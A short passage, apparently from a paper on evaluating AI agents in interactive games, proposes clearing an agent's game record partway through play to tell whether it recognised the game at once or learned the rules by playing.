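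In an interactive game, it is unclear what would count as an empty context, because the first screen already contains information. A workable substitute is to compare early play with late play, as ORBIT does by reporting each attempt separately. A more direct test would be to clear the agent's record of the game partway through and let it continue from the same position. An agent that had recognised the game at once would play almost as well as before, but one that had learned the rules by playing would have to work them out again.
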